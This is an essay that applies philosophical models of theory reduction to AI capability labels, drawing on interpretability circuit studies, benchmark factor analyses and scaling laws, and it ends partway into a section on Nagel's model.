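# Models of intertheoretic reduction applied to AI capability constructs

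## Capability labels, circuits and what reduction means

Intertheoretic reduction is a relation between two scientific theories in which one accounts for what the other describes. In the standard example, physicists use statistical mechanics, which describes the motions of molecules, to explain why the gas laws relating pressure, volume and temperature hold, at least approximately. Philosophers have argued about what such an explanation must contain since Ernest Nagel proposed his model of reduction in 1949, and philosophers of mind went on to ask whether psychology reduces to neuroscience.

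Evaluators and interpretability researchers study the same language models but share almost no vocabulary. Evaluators describe what a model can do, such as add, translate or reason, while interpretability researchers describe the parts of the trained network that produce its output.

### Ascribing a capability

A capability label is a word such as "addition" or "reasoning" that people apply to an AI system because of how it performs on tasks. The capability construct is the unobserved attribute that people think the label names and test scores measure.

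*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) sets out several choices that evaluators make in getting from a capability label to a score. The task is a mapping from inputs to required outputs. A test dataset supplies particular inputs and, in a benchmark, the desired outputs as well. The criterion is what makes an output good, such as correctness or fluency, and the metric is a mathematical function that serves as a numerical proxy for the criterion. Carro and colleagues warn that evaluators sometimes confuse the criterion with the metric, and then can no longer ask whether the metric suited its purpose.

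Different patterns of success can produce the same pass rate. Suppose a model attempts ten problems four times each and succeeds on 60% of the attempts. It may solve six problems every time and the other four never, or it may solve nine on some attempts but none on all four. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses a constructed example like this to distinguish lost capability from lost reliability within a single pass rate.

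Some researchers define capability statistically. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) equates capability with the average of this chance over a dataset, while accuracy is the average of p. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires the probability of success to exceed zero by a fixed margin, to exclude lucky guesses. Neither definition depends on why the answer is right.

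That omission matters to Harding and Sharadin (2024), whose *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* is the fullest philosophical treatment of the subject so far. They imagine a user who tells a language model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add. In a variant, the user requests a random number between 50 and 60. If the model draws evenly from those eleven integers, it outputs 57 once in eleven attempts on average, and by the formula above it has about an 85% chance of doing so at least once in twenty attempts.

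A wider set of sums would expose these two tricks, but real cases are harder to catch. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an earlier language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence entails another. Much of that success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance fell on examples that researchers built to defeat them. Similarly, GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset of cause-and-effect pairs. Both models had high, reliable benchmark scores, but it was still doubtful that they had the capability the label named.

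Their own analysis adds a condition. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More exactly, a model is able to do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions (such as prompt wording and sampling settings), this conditional reliably holds across test queries: if being directed at the task is the best explanation of the model's output, then the model succeeds. "Trying" here implies no will or intention. The analysis requires only some set of background conditions because a better prompt can raise performance without giving the model a new capability.

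Harding and Sharadin also offer a behavioural test for the "trying" clause. The output should change when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and otherwise stay the same. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when the request is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". The model instructed to output 57 fails the first half of the test, and the random-number model fails the second. An evaluator following their protocol discards the outputs that fail and scores the rest.

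This account depends mostly on the words "best explanation", which are also the source of its difficulties. If the definition is read as a bare conditional, it is also true of a model that never "tries", so Harding and Sharadin advise caution when few outputs pass the filter. They also concede that no behavioural test can distinguish two capabilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions. Evaluators may then have to intervene on the model's internal representations, so an account that starts from behaviour may also need the evidence about the network's internals that circuit research supplies.

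### The indirect-object circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a specified behaviour. Much of the research on circuits started with a 2022 study of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards.

GPT-2 small splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. Twelve layers update these lists in turn. Each layer has twelve attention heads. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, and copies information to it mainly from the positions with the largest weights. A component's activations are the values it produces on a particular input. After the last layer, the network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

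Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how this network completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is the indirect object, "Mary". They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the network gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

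To find the parts responsible, they intervened on the network in two ways.

- Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an average, to see what behaviour changes. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its usual value. Wang and colleagues therefore substituted the head's mean activation over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the fact that a name stands at that point and destroys the information about which name it is.
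- Activation patching replaces an internal activation with the value it takes on another input. If the output shifts, the component has a causal role. Wang and colleagues developed a refinement, path patching, that changes only the direct route from one head to another or to the output, and so keeps a head's direct effect apart from the effects it has through other heads.

Working backwards from the output, they found three main groups of heads, which correspond to the steps of a simple procedure: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Duplicate token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence and reduce the weight that the next group gives to "John". Name mover heads then copy the name with the most weight, normally "Mary". The full circuit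 has 26 heads in seven classes. The other four classes include backup heads, which take over when the name movers are removed.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit on its own reproduces the performance of the whole network. Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside their circuit and found that the average logit gap differed from the full network's 3.56 by 0.46, or 13%. The circuit is therefore usually said to achieve 87% of the network's performance. However, they left the network's other main component, the multilayer perceptrons, running throughout. When they knocked out all the perceptrons after the first layer, the network could no longer do the task, so the circuit's 26 heads depend on them to produce the behaviour.

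High faithfulness is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A cruder circuit, without the backup heads and some others, came within 0.1 of the full network. The circuit matches the network well in normal running but can differ greatly from it under intervention. When Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the two diverge, they found some that produced a difference of 3.09, nearly as large as the original effect.

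Another of their experiments bears on the label itself. If the network works by detecting repetition, repeating Mary's name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names occurred twice. The network then rated John, the subject, as more likely than Mary 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. A control with an extra mention of John gave 0.4%. They add that they do not fully understand the mechanism behind these errors, and that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

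Harding and Sharadin do not discuss this case, but their test is easy to apply to it. If the question is whether the network can identify indirect objects in English, the mention of Mary's good day is an irrelevant perturbation and should not change the answer. Yet the network's answer is wrong in nearly a quarter of cases. "Identifies the indirect object" and "outputs the name that occurs once" predict the same completions on the original templates, but only the second gives reason to expect errors on the altered sentences. An evaluator who cares only about the 15 templates could still keep the first label, because Harding and Sharadin count only perturbations that could arise where the model is used.

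Even the measured success rate depends on the scoring rule. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on this task and treats roughly 80% as the expected range. The 99.3% figure from 2022 measures only how often the model preferred the right name to one other name. The average probability of the right name in that study was 49%, so a stricter rule could well produce a lower figure.

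Researchers have since become less confident that attention heads are the right parts to look for. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that individual heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers now look for units that are spread across many neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They think that which parts to distinguish depends on what the researcher wants to predict or control. If they are right, the lower-level description in any reduction is partly a matter of choice.

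### Reduction, elimination and dependence

Saying that x reduces to y means that y is more basic and that x, in J. J. C. Smart's phrase, does not exist "over and above" y. Philosophers disagree about what x and y stand for. In the philosophy of science, they have mostly been theories, with the reduced theory at a higher level than the reducing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* describes Patricia Churchland's view that one phenomenon reduces to another only in a derivative sense, because the theory of the first reduces to the theory of the second. Others reverse this order and say that everyday chemistry reduces to scientific chemistry because water is H₂O. On Churchland's view, nobody can reduce "addition" to a circuit in an AI model without first having a theory in which "addition" has an explanatory role, and it is far from clear that a list of benchmark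 scores is such a theory.

A successful reduction normally retains the higher-level kind. If thoughts reduce to brain states, and brain states are real, then thoughts are real too. In other cases the lower-level science eliminates the kind. Chemists who adopted the oxygen theory of combustion stopped believing in phlogiston rather than discovering what it was made of. Whether elimination counts as a sort of reduction is a matter of terminology, but it differs substantially from retention. Wang and colleagues' result could support either. Some readers will say that they discovered how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, while others will say they discovered that the model doesn't identify indirect objects and that "outputs the unrepeated name" should replace the old label.

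Both readers can agree that the behaviour depends on the network's weights, the numbers fixed in training. Two copies of a network with the same weights and the same input compute the same logits, and if the sampling procedure and random seed are also the same, they produce the same text. Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience, which means that there can be no difference at the higher level without some difference at the lower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supervenience is generally considered too weak for reduction, because it is compatible even with a dualism on which mental properties are something extra, arising from physical ones by special laws of nature.

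A neural network's capabilities clearly depend on its weights, but so does any other behaviour one could label. A model's tendency to write sentences whose third word has five letters depends on its weights as much as its success at arithmetic does. An evaluator therefore cannot use this dependence to decide which labels name something worth keeping, or whether a circuit finding has confirmed one label and undermined another.

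Critics have also called mechanistic interpretability, the field that searches for circuits, "reductionist", though this is a different dispute. Williams and colleagues think researchers can dismiss the charge, because one can look for mechanisms without treating the lower levels as more important or more real than the higher ones. This reply seems right, but it only addresses the ranking of levels. A researcher who ranks no level above the others still has to explain how a circuit bears on a capability claim.

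An evaluator says that a model can add, and a researcher describes the circuit that produces its sums. The capability depends on the circuit, but philosophers disagree about what further relation must hold for the researcher's description to explain, correct or discredit the evaluator's statement. Nagel required the higher-level theory to be logically derived from the lower-level one, with bridge laws connecting their vocabularies. Kenneth Schaffner allowed the derivation to yield a corrected version of the higher-level theory. The new wave reductionists, among them Clifford Hooker and Paul Churchland, construct an image of the old theory inside the new one and ask how closely it resembles the original. In functional reduction, one defines a property by the role it plays and then looks for whatever plays that role. John Bickle's ruthless reductionism bases its standard on laboratory interventions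 and their effects on behaviour, and some philosophers of mechanism decline to speak of reduction. All of them were writing about physics, biology or the mind. Hardly anyone has applied their models systematically to AI capabilities, and applying one to a circuit extends it beyond what its author claimed.

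## Whether capability labels form a theory that could be reduced

In Nagel's model, reducing a theory means deriving it from another theory, so there has to be a theory at the upper level. Suppose evaluators report that an AI model answered 80% of some arithmetic questions correctly and solved 60% of some logic puzzles. Someone with a complete description of the network could explain both scores, but that would explain two facts about one AI model without reducing a theory.

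Philosophers disagree about what a theory is, but they usually expect it to contain generalizations. For capability labels, these would connect one label with another, as in "models that hold more information in working memory reason better". The generalizations should also support counterfactuals, meaning that they imply what would happen if a model were different. Every model above a certain score on some leaderboard may have come out after 2022, but this doesn't imply that the same model would have scored lower if its developer had released it in 2021.

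Finally, a theory should explain something. Saying that a model got some sums right because it "can add" explains very little if the label means only that the model gets such sums right. It explains more if the label also leads us to expect success on longer sums, sums written in words and shopping bills.

### Taxonomies and networks

Some lists of capabilities already have a structure. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) sorts 14 domains and 91 subskills into three layers. The lowest layer contains perception, attention and memory, the middle contains reasoning, language and theory of mind (working out what others believe and want), and the top includes planning and moral reasoning. By the paper's definition, one capability supports another when performance on the second typically draws on representations or operations associated with the first.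 For example, theory of mind supports moral reasoning because judging an action can require knowing what the agent intended.

These generalizations connect labels, so the taxonomy is more than a list. However, Fang and colleagues treat them as hypotheses and acknowledge that they have not independently validated them. They add that a lower capability that supports a higher one need not be sufficient for it, that instances of the higher one may depend on it to different degrees, and that language models may not work as people do. It is hard to think of a test result that would contradict a claim with so many qualifications. Fang and colleagues also describe models that do well at multi-step reasoning but are unreliable at counting, which is at least a difficulty for the idea that advanced capabilities depend on basic ones.

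Fang and colleagues mapped 15,934 papers onto the taxonomy and found that theory of mind and social reasoning occurred together about 31 times as often as they would if the two topics were independent. This measures which topics researchers study together, and it gives no reason to think that a model that is good at one will be good at the other. A classification can support predictions about the things it classifies, as when Mendeleev used his periodic table to predict the properties of elements that nobody had isolated, but someone has to make those predictions and check them.

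Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, proposes something closer to a theory. The paper is about construct validity, or whether a test measures the attribute its users think it measures. Psychologists have three main accounts of construct validity, which have quite different implications for reduction.

On Denny Borsboom's causal account of validity, a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in test scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for language models, because it's unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Freiesleben also says that interpretability researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, and not for anything as broad as reasoning,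 so known circuits give a defender of the account little support. On Borsboom's account, evaluators would therefore need something like a successful reduction before they could claim that a reasoning benchmark was valid.

The inferential account, which Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed, treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts it to machine learning with the schema M(F) ∧ A → I, in which the measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply an inference I. Evaluators can infer how a model will do on new questions of the same kind by assuming that the test questions are independent of the model, drawn at random from one distribution, and numerous. To infer a broader ability, they need further assumptions about how the questions relate to it. This discipline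 is useful for evaluators, but it leaves open what the ability is, which is Freiesleben's main complaint about the inferential account. It would also leave a reductionist without a theory to derive, since it supplies only a collection of arguments about scores.

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. On this view, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of laws, correlations and theoretical expectations. For reasoning, he borrows the network from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human cognitive abilities. The model has narrow tasks at the bottom, such as continuing a number sequence, then broad capabilities, such as reasoning and working memory, and a general factor, *g*, at the top. A capability is a weighted composite of tasks, and *g* accounts for the tendency of people who are good at one capability to be good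 at the others.

An evaluator following Freiesleben would write down the network before building any benchmark. In his example, reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. After designing and checking a benchmark for each task, the evaluator would combine the results into capability scores and look at how these vary across many models, checking that the expected correlations appear (convergent analysis) and that unrelated capabilities don't correlate (discriminant analysis).

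Such a network clearly has generalizations that evaluators can test, but it is less clear what follows when a test fails. Freiesleben mentions studies suggesting that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Either the benchmarks are bad or the network is wrong about language models, and he thinks researchers should usually suspect the benchmarks first. Given the state of benchmarks, I think most evaluators would agree, but if they always blamed the benchmarks, no result could count against the network. Revising the network also has a drawback, since by Freiesleben's account it changes what "reasoning" means.

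Counterfactuals are a harder problem, because a correlation between working memory and reasoning across models doesn't imply that improving one model's working memory would improve its reasoning. Freiesleben quotes Borsboom's objection that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size", and replies that if there are causal structures, correlations will be among their consequences. On this view, fitting the network is necessary for having found such a structure, which is a reasonable but fairly modest claim.

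### Factors behind benchmark scores

Statisticians have a standard way of testing networks like this. In a latent factor model, each AI model has a few unobserved quantities, called factors, and its benchmark scores depend on them:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores on p benchmarks, f is its list of scores on k factors (with k smaller than p), L is a p × k table of numbers called loadings, and e is the error specific to each benchmark. A loading measures how strongly scores on a benchmark depend on a factor. If a logic benchmark has a loading of 0.9 on the first factor and 0.1 on the second, then differences between models in the first factor affect their scores on that benchmark much more than differences in the second.

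In the simplest case, with one factor, standardized scores and independent errors, the equation implies that the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, imply a correlation of 0.72. A factor model therefore entails relations between test scores that may not hold.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews two earlier attempts. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues fitted three factors to the scores of 29 language models on 34 tasks, and named them language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The fit was poor by the usual standards, perhaps because the sample was small. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, so it may have been measuring model size.

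In 2024, Ilić and Gignac chose their factors in advance from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, including fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. This is close to the test that Freiesleben recommends. They removed redundant models from a public leaderboard, going from 3,862 to 591, and couldn't find an acceptable fit for a factor model that divided the benchmarks in this way. A model with a general factor and a second factor that mixed reading and writing with domain knowledge did fit. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for about 66% of the variance. These results are some evidence for Kearns's view that one can't transfer the whole human scheme to language models without distorting it. They don't refute the human network, because the leaderboard had few benchmarks and none was designed to measure these constructs.

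Kearns's study used 4,395 models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that were difficult for language models when it was released. An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the subtasks' shared variance and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19. Kearns thinks this factor is a proxy for model size, so he built a "structured capabilities model" in which the factors depend partly on the logarithm of the parameter count and scores follow an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line. This model has two large factors, explaining 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and a third explaining 14%.

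Kearns's results don't quite support his conclusion that including size reveals the general factor to be an illusion. He also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three main factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. No factor dominated even without size, so the curve probably removed the general factor. Size also doesn't account for most of the tendency of scores to rise together. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns subtracted what parameter count could predict. Parameter count ignores the amount of training data, so a better measure of scale might remove more of the correlation.

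Kearns tested whether the remaining factors predict anything new, which bears on whether they are capabilities. He left out each subtask in turn, fitted the relation between the factors and that subtask on the weakest 80% of models, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, against 3.56 for predictions from size alone. This large improvement suggests that the scores have some real structure beyond size. A rival method based on principal components, which has no separate term for errors in individual benchmarks, had an error of 1.47. Kearns reports that the difference between the two methods isn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask.

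Even if the structure is real, the factors don't match the labels very well. The first loads on counting objects, parsing logical expressions and recommending films. The second loads moderately on logical deduction and strongly on detecting sarcasm, and the third on keeping track of objects as people swap them around. An evaluator would normally call several of these tasks "reasoning", but they belong to different factors. If someone eventually reduces a theory of this kind, the theory will be about factors and may not include "reasoning". Kearns also warns that his model is purely observational, so it doesn't support claims about the effects of intervening on a factor.

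### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are the best candidates for laws in this field. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as a power of its size, its training data and the computation used in training. Developers rely on these laws to decide what to train, so they routinely use them to work out counterfactuals, such as how much lower the error would have been with ten times the computation.

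But such a law contains no capability labels. It relates resources to prediction error, which doesn't determine what a model can do on a particular task. Kearns cites an arithmetic task on which accuracy seemed negligible until training used about 10²² operations, then began to rise suddenly. Researchers disagree about whether jumps like this are real, since they can depend on the scoring method, and the law for prediction error doesn't settle the question.

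Some researchers have extended scaling laws to benchmarks. David Owen's version, as Kearns presents it, is b = σ(β log c + α), where b is the benchmark score, c is the computation used in training, α and β are numbers fitted for each benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 1. In the version by Ruan and colleagues, computation determines a short list of numbers for each model, which they call a capability vector, and this vector determines the benchmark scores. Within a family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama 3.1, the same coefficients relate computation to the capability vector.

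"Capability" in this law is a name for a statistical summary. Ruan and colleagues obtain the capability vector by compressing benchmark scores, and the first of its three components explains about 80% of the variance. The law seems to give a reductionist what they need, because it includes capabilities, but saying that one of the components is mathematical reasoning, for example, would be a further claim.

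Scaling laws could even make the labels redundant. If scores on two benchmarks rise together only because both rise with scale, there is nothing left for a shared capability to explain. The correlation of 0.48 that remains in Kearns's data is a reason to doubt that scale fully explains the relation. His fits for individual subtasks are another reason, since parameter count explains 52% of the variance on a task about humorous misspellings of names but only 12% on a puzzle about who is lying.

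### Capacities without laws

Robert Cummins, a philosopher of psychology, would say that this search for laws is a mistake. In his 2000 essay *"How Does It Work?" versus "What Are the Laws?"*, he points out that psychologists rarely explain anything by citing a law. They discover regularities, but they call them "effects" and then try to explain them. In the McGurk effect, what people hear a speaker say changes with the lip movements they see. Citing the effect doesn't explain why someone hears the wrong consonant, because the mishearing is itself the effect.

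Cummins holds that psychologists mainly want to explain capacities, such as seeing depth or understanding a sentence, and that they do this by analysing a capacity into simpler ones and showing how these are organized. Wang and colleagues explained the indirect-object behaviour of GPT-2 small in this way, without citing any law about indirect objects. Philosophers of mechanism have developed this account much further. If it is right, whether capability labels form a theory is the wrong question, because the labels name things to be explained and aren't meant to explain them.

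I think Cummins is right that "the model can reason" seldom explains much, but a generalization about capabilities could be worth deriving from facts about networks even if it explained nothing itself. The gas laws are also effects in his sense, since they state how pressure varies with volume without explaining why, yet they are the standard example of a successful reduction. This example weakens the third requirement on a reducible theory, but not the demand for generalizations that would still hold if things were different.

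Cummins's own examples also show that capacities come with testable relations. He imagines two systems that multiply. One uses the method of partial products taught in school, and the other adds the number to itself repeatedly, so multiplying by 24 takes it twice as long as multiplying by 12. A psychologist can use the difference in timing to work out which method a system uses. Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test relies on differences of this sort too. Anyone who ascribes a capacity is committed to some relations like these. A nomological network adds relations between capacities.

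A helpful comparison is Paul Churchland's 1981 argument that our ordinary talk of beliefs and desires is an empirical theory. On his view, the theory has laws, though people seldom state them. For example, someone who fears that p wants p to be false, and someone who believes both that p and that if p then q will, barring confusion or distraction, believe that q. Words like "belief" get their meaning from these laws. Churchland thought the theory was probably false because it had made little progress in centuries and did not help explain sleep, memory or mental illness. Neuroscientists might therefore eliminate beliefs as chemists eliminated phlogiston. Some philosophers instead think that we predict others by imagining ourselves in their place, without using a theory.

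Even if Churchland is right about beliefs, that doesn't make capability labels a theory, because they don't have laws of that sort attached to them. But people do attach expectations to these labels, which they bring from dealing with each other. As Freiesleben observes, we expect a person who reasons well to handle both mathematics and complicated legal cases, and to have related strengths such as a good memory. Someone who hears that a language model "can reason" will tend to expect the same of it. These expectations form a rough theory, which could be true of people and false of language models. So the best reason to eliminate a label would be that the expectations fail, rather than that nobody found a part of the network that corresponds to it.

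### Components shared between tasks

If a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs, then explaining one task is not enough to reduce it. Suppose a network of constructs connects addition with solving word problems and separates both from detecting sarcasm. A researcher who finds the circuit for two-digit sums has explained performance on one task. A reduction must also explain why models that add better are better at word problems, and why neither ability has much to do with detecting sarcasm.

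Performance on addition and word problems could improve together for at least two reasons. The two tasks may use some of the same components, so training that improves those components improves both. Or they may use different components that improve together because larger models with more training get better at almost everything. Benchmark scores are compatible with both explanations, so researchers have to look inside the networks to distinguish them.

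*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gave some early evidence that different tasks share components. It compared the indirect-object task with one in which the prompt lists three objects of different colours and asks for the colour of one. In GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the network that Wang and colleagues studied, the two tasks shared 25 of their 32 most important attention heads. Both tasks involve noticing a repeated word and using it to choose what to copy, though the repeated name is the one to ignore, while the repeated object is the one to look for.

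The network was much worse at colours, with an accuracy of 49.6%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three. Merullo and colleagues found that the heads that suppress the repeated name were also active on the colour task, but were suppressing all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. When they adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave more as it does with names, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is better evidence than the overlap alone because it shows how changing components shared by two tasks affects one of them. It also connects two tasks that evaluators would be unlikely to put under one label. "Choosing among candidates in the context" would cover both, but that capability appears on few benchmarks.

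However, overlap is easy to find. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined six tasks in five models, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and science questions, using two automated methods that estimate the importance of every component at once. When the components were attention heads and whole perceptron blocks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit with the first method, and 5.4 points more with the second. In one model, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were perceptron blocks. These shared components probably do general work that any task needs, in which case sharing them is not evidence of a common capability.

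The circuit found for a task also depends heavily on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Under the first method, circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, whereas the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

Other results need the same caution. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that in Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, the circuits for any two of several judging tasks share about half or more of their components, and interprets this as a common evaluator inside the model. Without a comparison with unrelated tasks, the shared components could just as well be ones the model uses for many kinds of task. Circuits can overlap only modestly even when the label is the same. In *Data-driven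 Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for different variants of one task had a mean overlap of 0.30 to 0.66 in their most important connections.

In Li and Subramani's experiments, ablating a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 points more than ablating another task's. But few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Those that appeared in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Most of the neurons are therefore specific to particular questions, unlike the larger components, which are common to nearly all of them.

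In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found groups of tasks that resemble broad capabilities. They took 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. In six models, they identified the 0.1% of neurons most important for each task. These sets of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. When they replaced the activations of one task's neurons with values from an altered version of the problem, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the domain and 2.5% on tasks outside it. The effect was weakest for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9% within the domain and 2.0% outside it.

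These groups might reflect vocabulary, since social problems mention people and physical ones mention objects. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which represents such words but can't solve the reasoning problems, and found only a division between language and everything else. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) controlled the wording more directly in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* They found similar circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" when the model had to calculate the answer, and different circuits for the same expression when it only had to spell it out. This is an internal counterpart of Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test, in which changing the task should matter but rewording it shouldn't.

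These studies recover some of the relations in a nomological network. Arithmetic is grouped with logic and computer code and separated from grammar, as a theory of human abilities might predict. But the studies make the general factor more puzzling. Kearns found that scores on very different subtasks rise together, while Han and colleagues found that tasks in different domains have few important neurons in common. The simplest explanation is that scale improves separate mechanisms at the same time. Another possibility is that the general factor depends on the perceptron blocks that all of Li and Subramani's tasks shared. A search for the top 0.1% of neurons could easily miss these blocks.

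Researchers could test this by measuring neuron overlap and score correlations on the same tasks and models. Han and colleagues report that the pattern of overlaps was similar in all six of their models, so a study could check whether pairs of tasks that share more neurons also have more closely correlated scores after controlling for model size. If they do, facts about circuits would explain at least part of why two capabilities rise together. Li and Subramani leave open the closely related question of whether heavy reuse of components on one task predicts that a model will generalize to related ones.

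## Nagel's model and the derivation of behaviour from circuits

On Nagel's model, a researcher reduces a regularity in a network's behaviour by deriving it logically from a description of the network. Nagel developed this model in *The Structure of Science* (1961), mostly with examples from physics. Philosophers have since criticized nearly every part of it, but many of their models of reduction began as attempts to fix his.

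### Nagel's conditions and the gas law

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* presents Nagel's model as two formal conditions. Derivability requires that the laws of the reduced theory follow logically from those of the reducing theory and auxiliary assumptions. Connectability requires a bridge law to link any term found only in the reduced theory to the vocabulary of the reducing theory. For example, a statement about temperature cannot be validly derived from premises that never mention temperature, so a bridge law has to supply the link.

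Nagel insisted on deduction because it preserves truth. Anyone who accepts the reducing theory, the bridge laws and the auxiliary assumptions must also accept the reduced law, and can keep using it for predictions, with a better understanding of why it works.

Deduction alone is easy to achieve, however, because every theory follows from itself and people can invent bridge laws to get the conclusion they want. Nagel therefore added non-formal conditions. The theories and bridge laws must be well established rather than arbitrarily chosen, and the reducing theory must be "fertile in usable suggestions" for the reduced science, adding to its laws or correcting them.

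His main example was the reduction of thermodynamics to statistical mechanics, and the usual illustration is the ideal gas law. Suppose that N molecules of mass m fly around in a cubic box with sides of length L and volume V. A molecule that hits a wall at speed v_x bounces back, which changes its momentum by 2mv_x, and it returns to the same wall after a time of 2L/v_x. On average it pushes on the wall with a force of mv_x²/L. Adding up the molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives a pressure of p = Nm⟨v_x²⟩/V, where the angle brackets stand for an average. Since the molecules have no preferred direction, ⟨v_x²⟩ is one third of ⟨v²⟩. The mean kinetic energy ⟨E⟩ is ½m⟨v²⟩, so

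pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩

This is a result about molecules, and temperature doesn't appear in it. The bridge law is ⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Substituting it gives

pV = (2/3)N × (3/2)kT = NkT

which is the ideal gas law. Real gases obey this law only approximately, and reduced theories that are false as they stand are the problem that Schaffner later tried to solve.

Even this example is open to objection. Kuipers (1982) pointed out that the derivation also works in reverse, since the gas law and the bridge law together entail pV = (2/3)N⟨E⟩. If reduction is just derivation with a bridge law, the kinetic result and the gas law reduce to each other, but reduction is supposed to go one way. Paul Needham goes further and denies that the temperature of a gas reduces to the average kinetic energy of its molecules at all. He also doubts that one can separate the reducing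 theory from its bridge laws as Nagel's model requires.

### What a bridge law states

Nagel mentioned three kinds of link that a bridge law might express. It might state a connection of meaning, so that "temperature" would mean "average kinetic energy". This is hard to believe, because people measured temperatures long before they had a kinetic theory. It might be a convention that scientists adopt, in which case no experiment could refute it. Or it might state an empirical fact, which scientists can test. Nagel thought that the bridge laws in any nontrivial reduction should be hypotheses of this last kind.

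Philosophers disagree about what sort of fact a bridge law states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think a correlation is enough, so that a certain temperature and a certain mean kinetic energy need only occur together. Others, including Lawrence Sklar and Raphael van Riel, think bridge laws state identities. In 1970 Nagel allowed for both.

The choice affects what a reduction explains. If temperature and mean kinetic energy only occur together, the derivation explains the gas law but leaves their correlation as a new law to explain. If they are the same property, there is no correlation left to explain, just as we need no law of nature to explain why Venus is always where the morning star is. But an identity is harder to establish, because the data that support it usually support the correlation equally well.

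Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, favour the weaker reading. They argue that the well-known difficulties for Nagel's model either disappear on closer inspection or are real philosophical questions that don't refute it. The status of bridge laws seems to be one of the real questions, and it arises again when one tries to derive a network's behaviour from its circuit.

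### Addition on a circle

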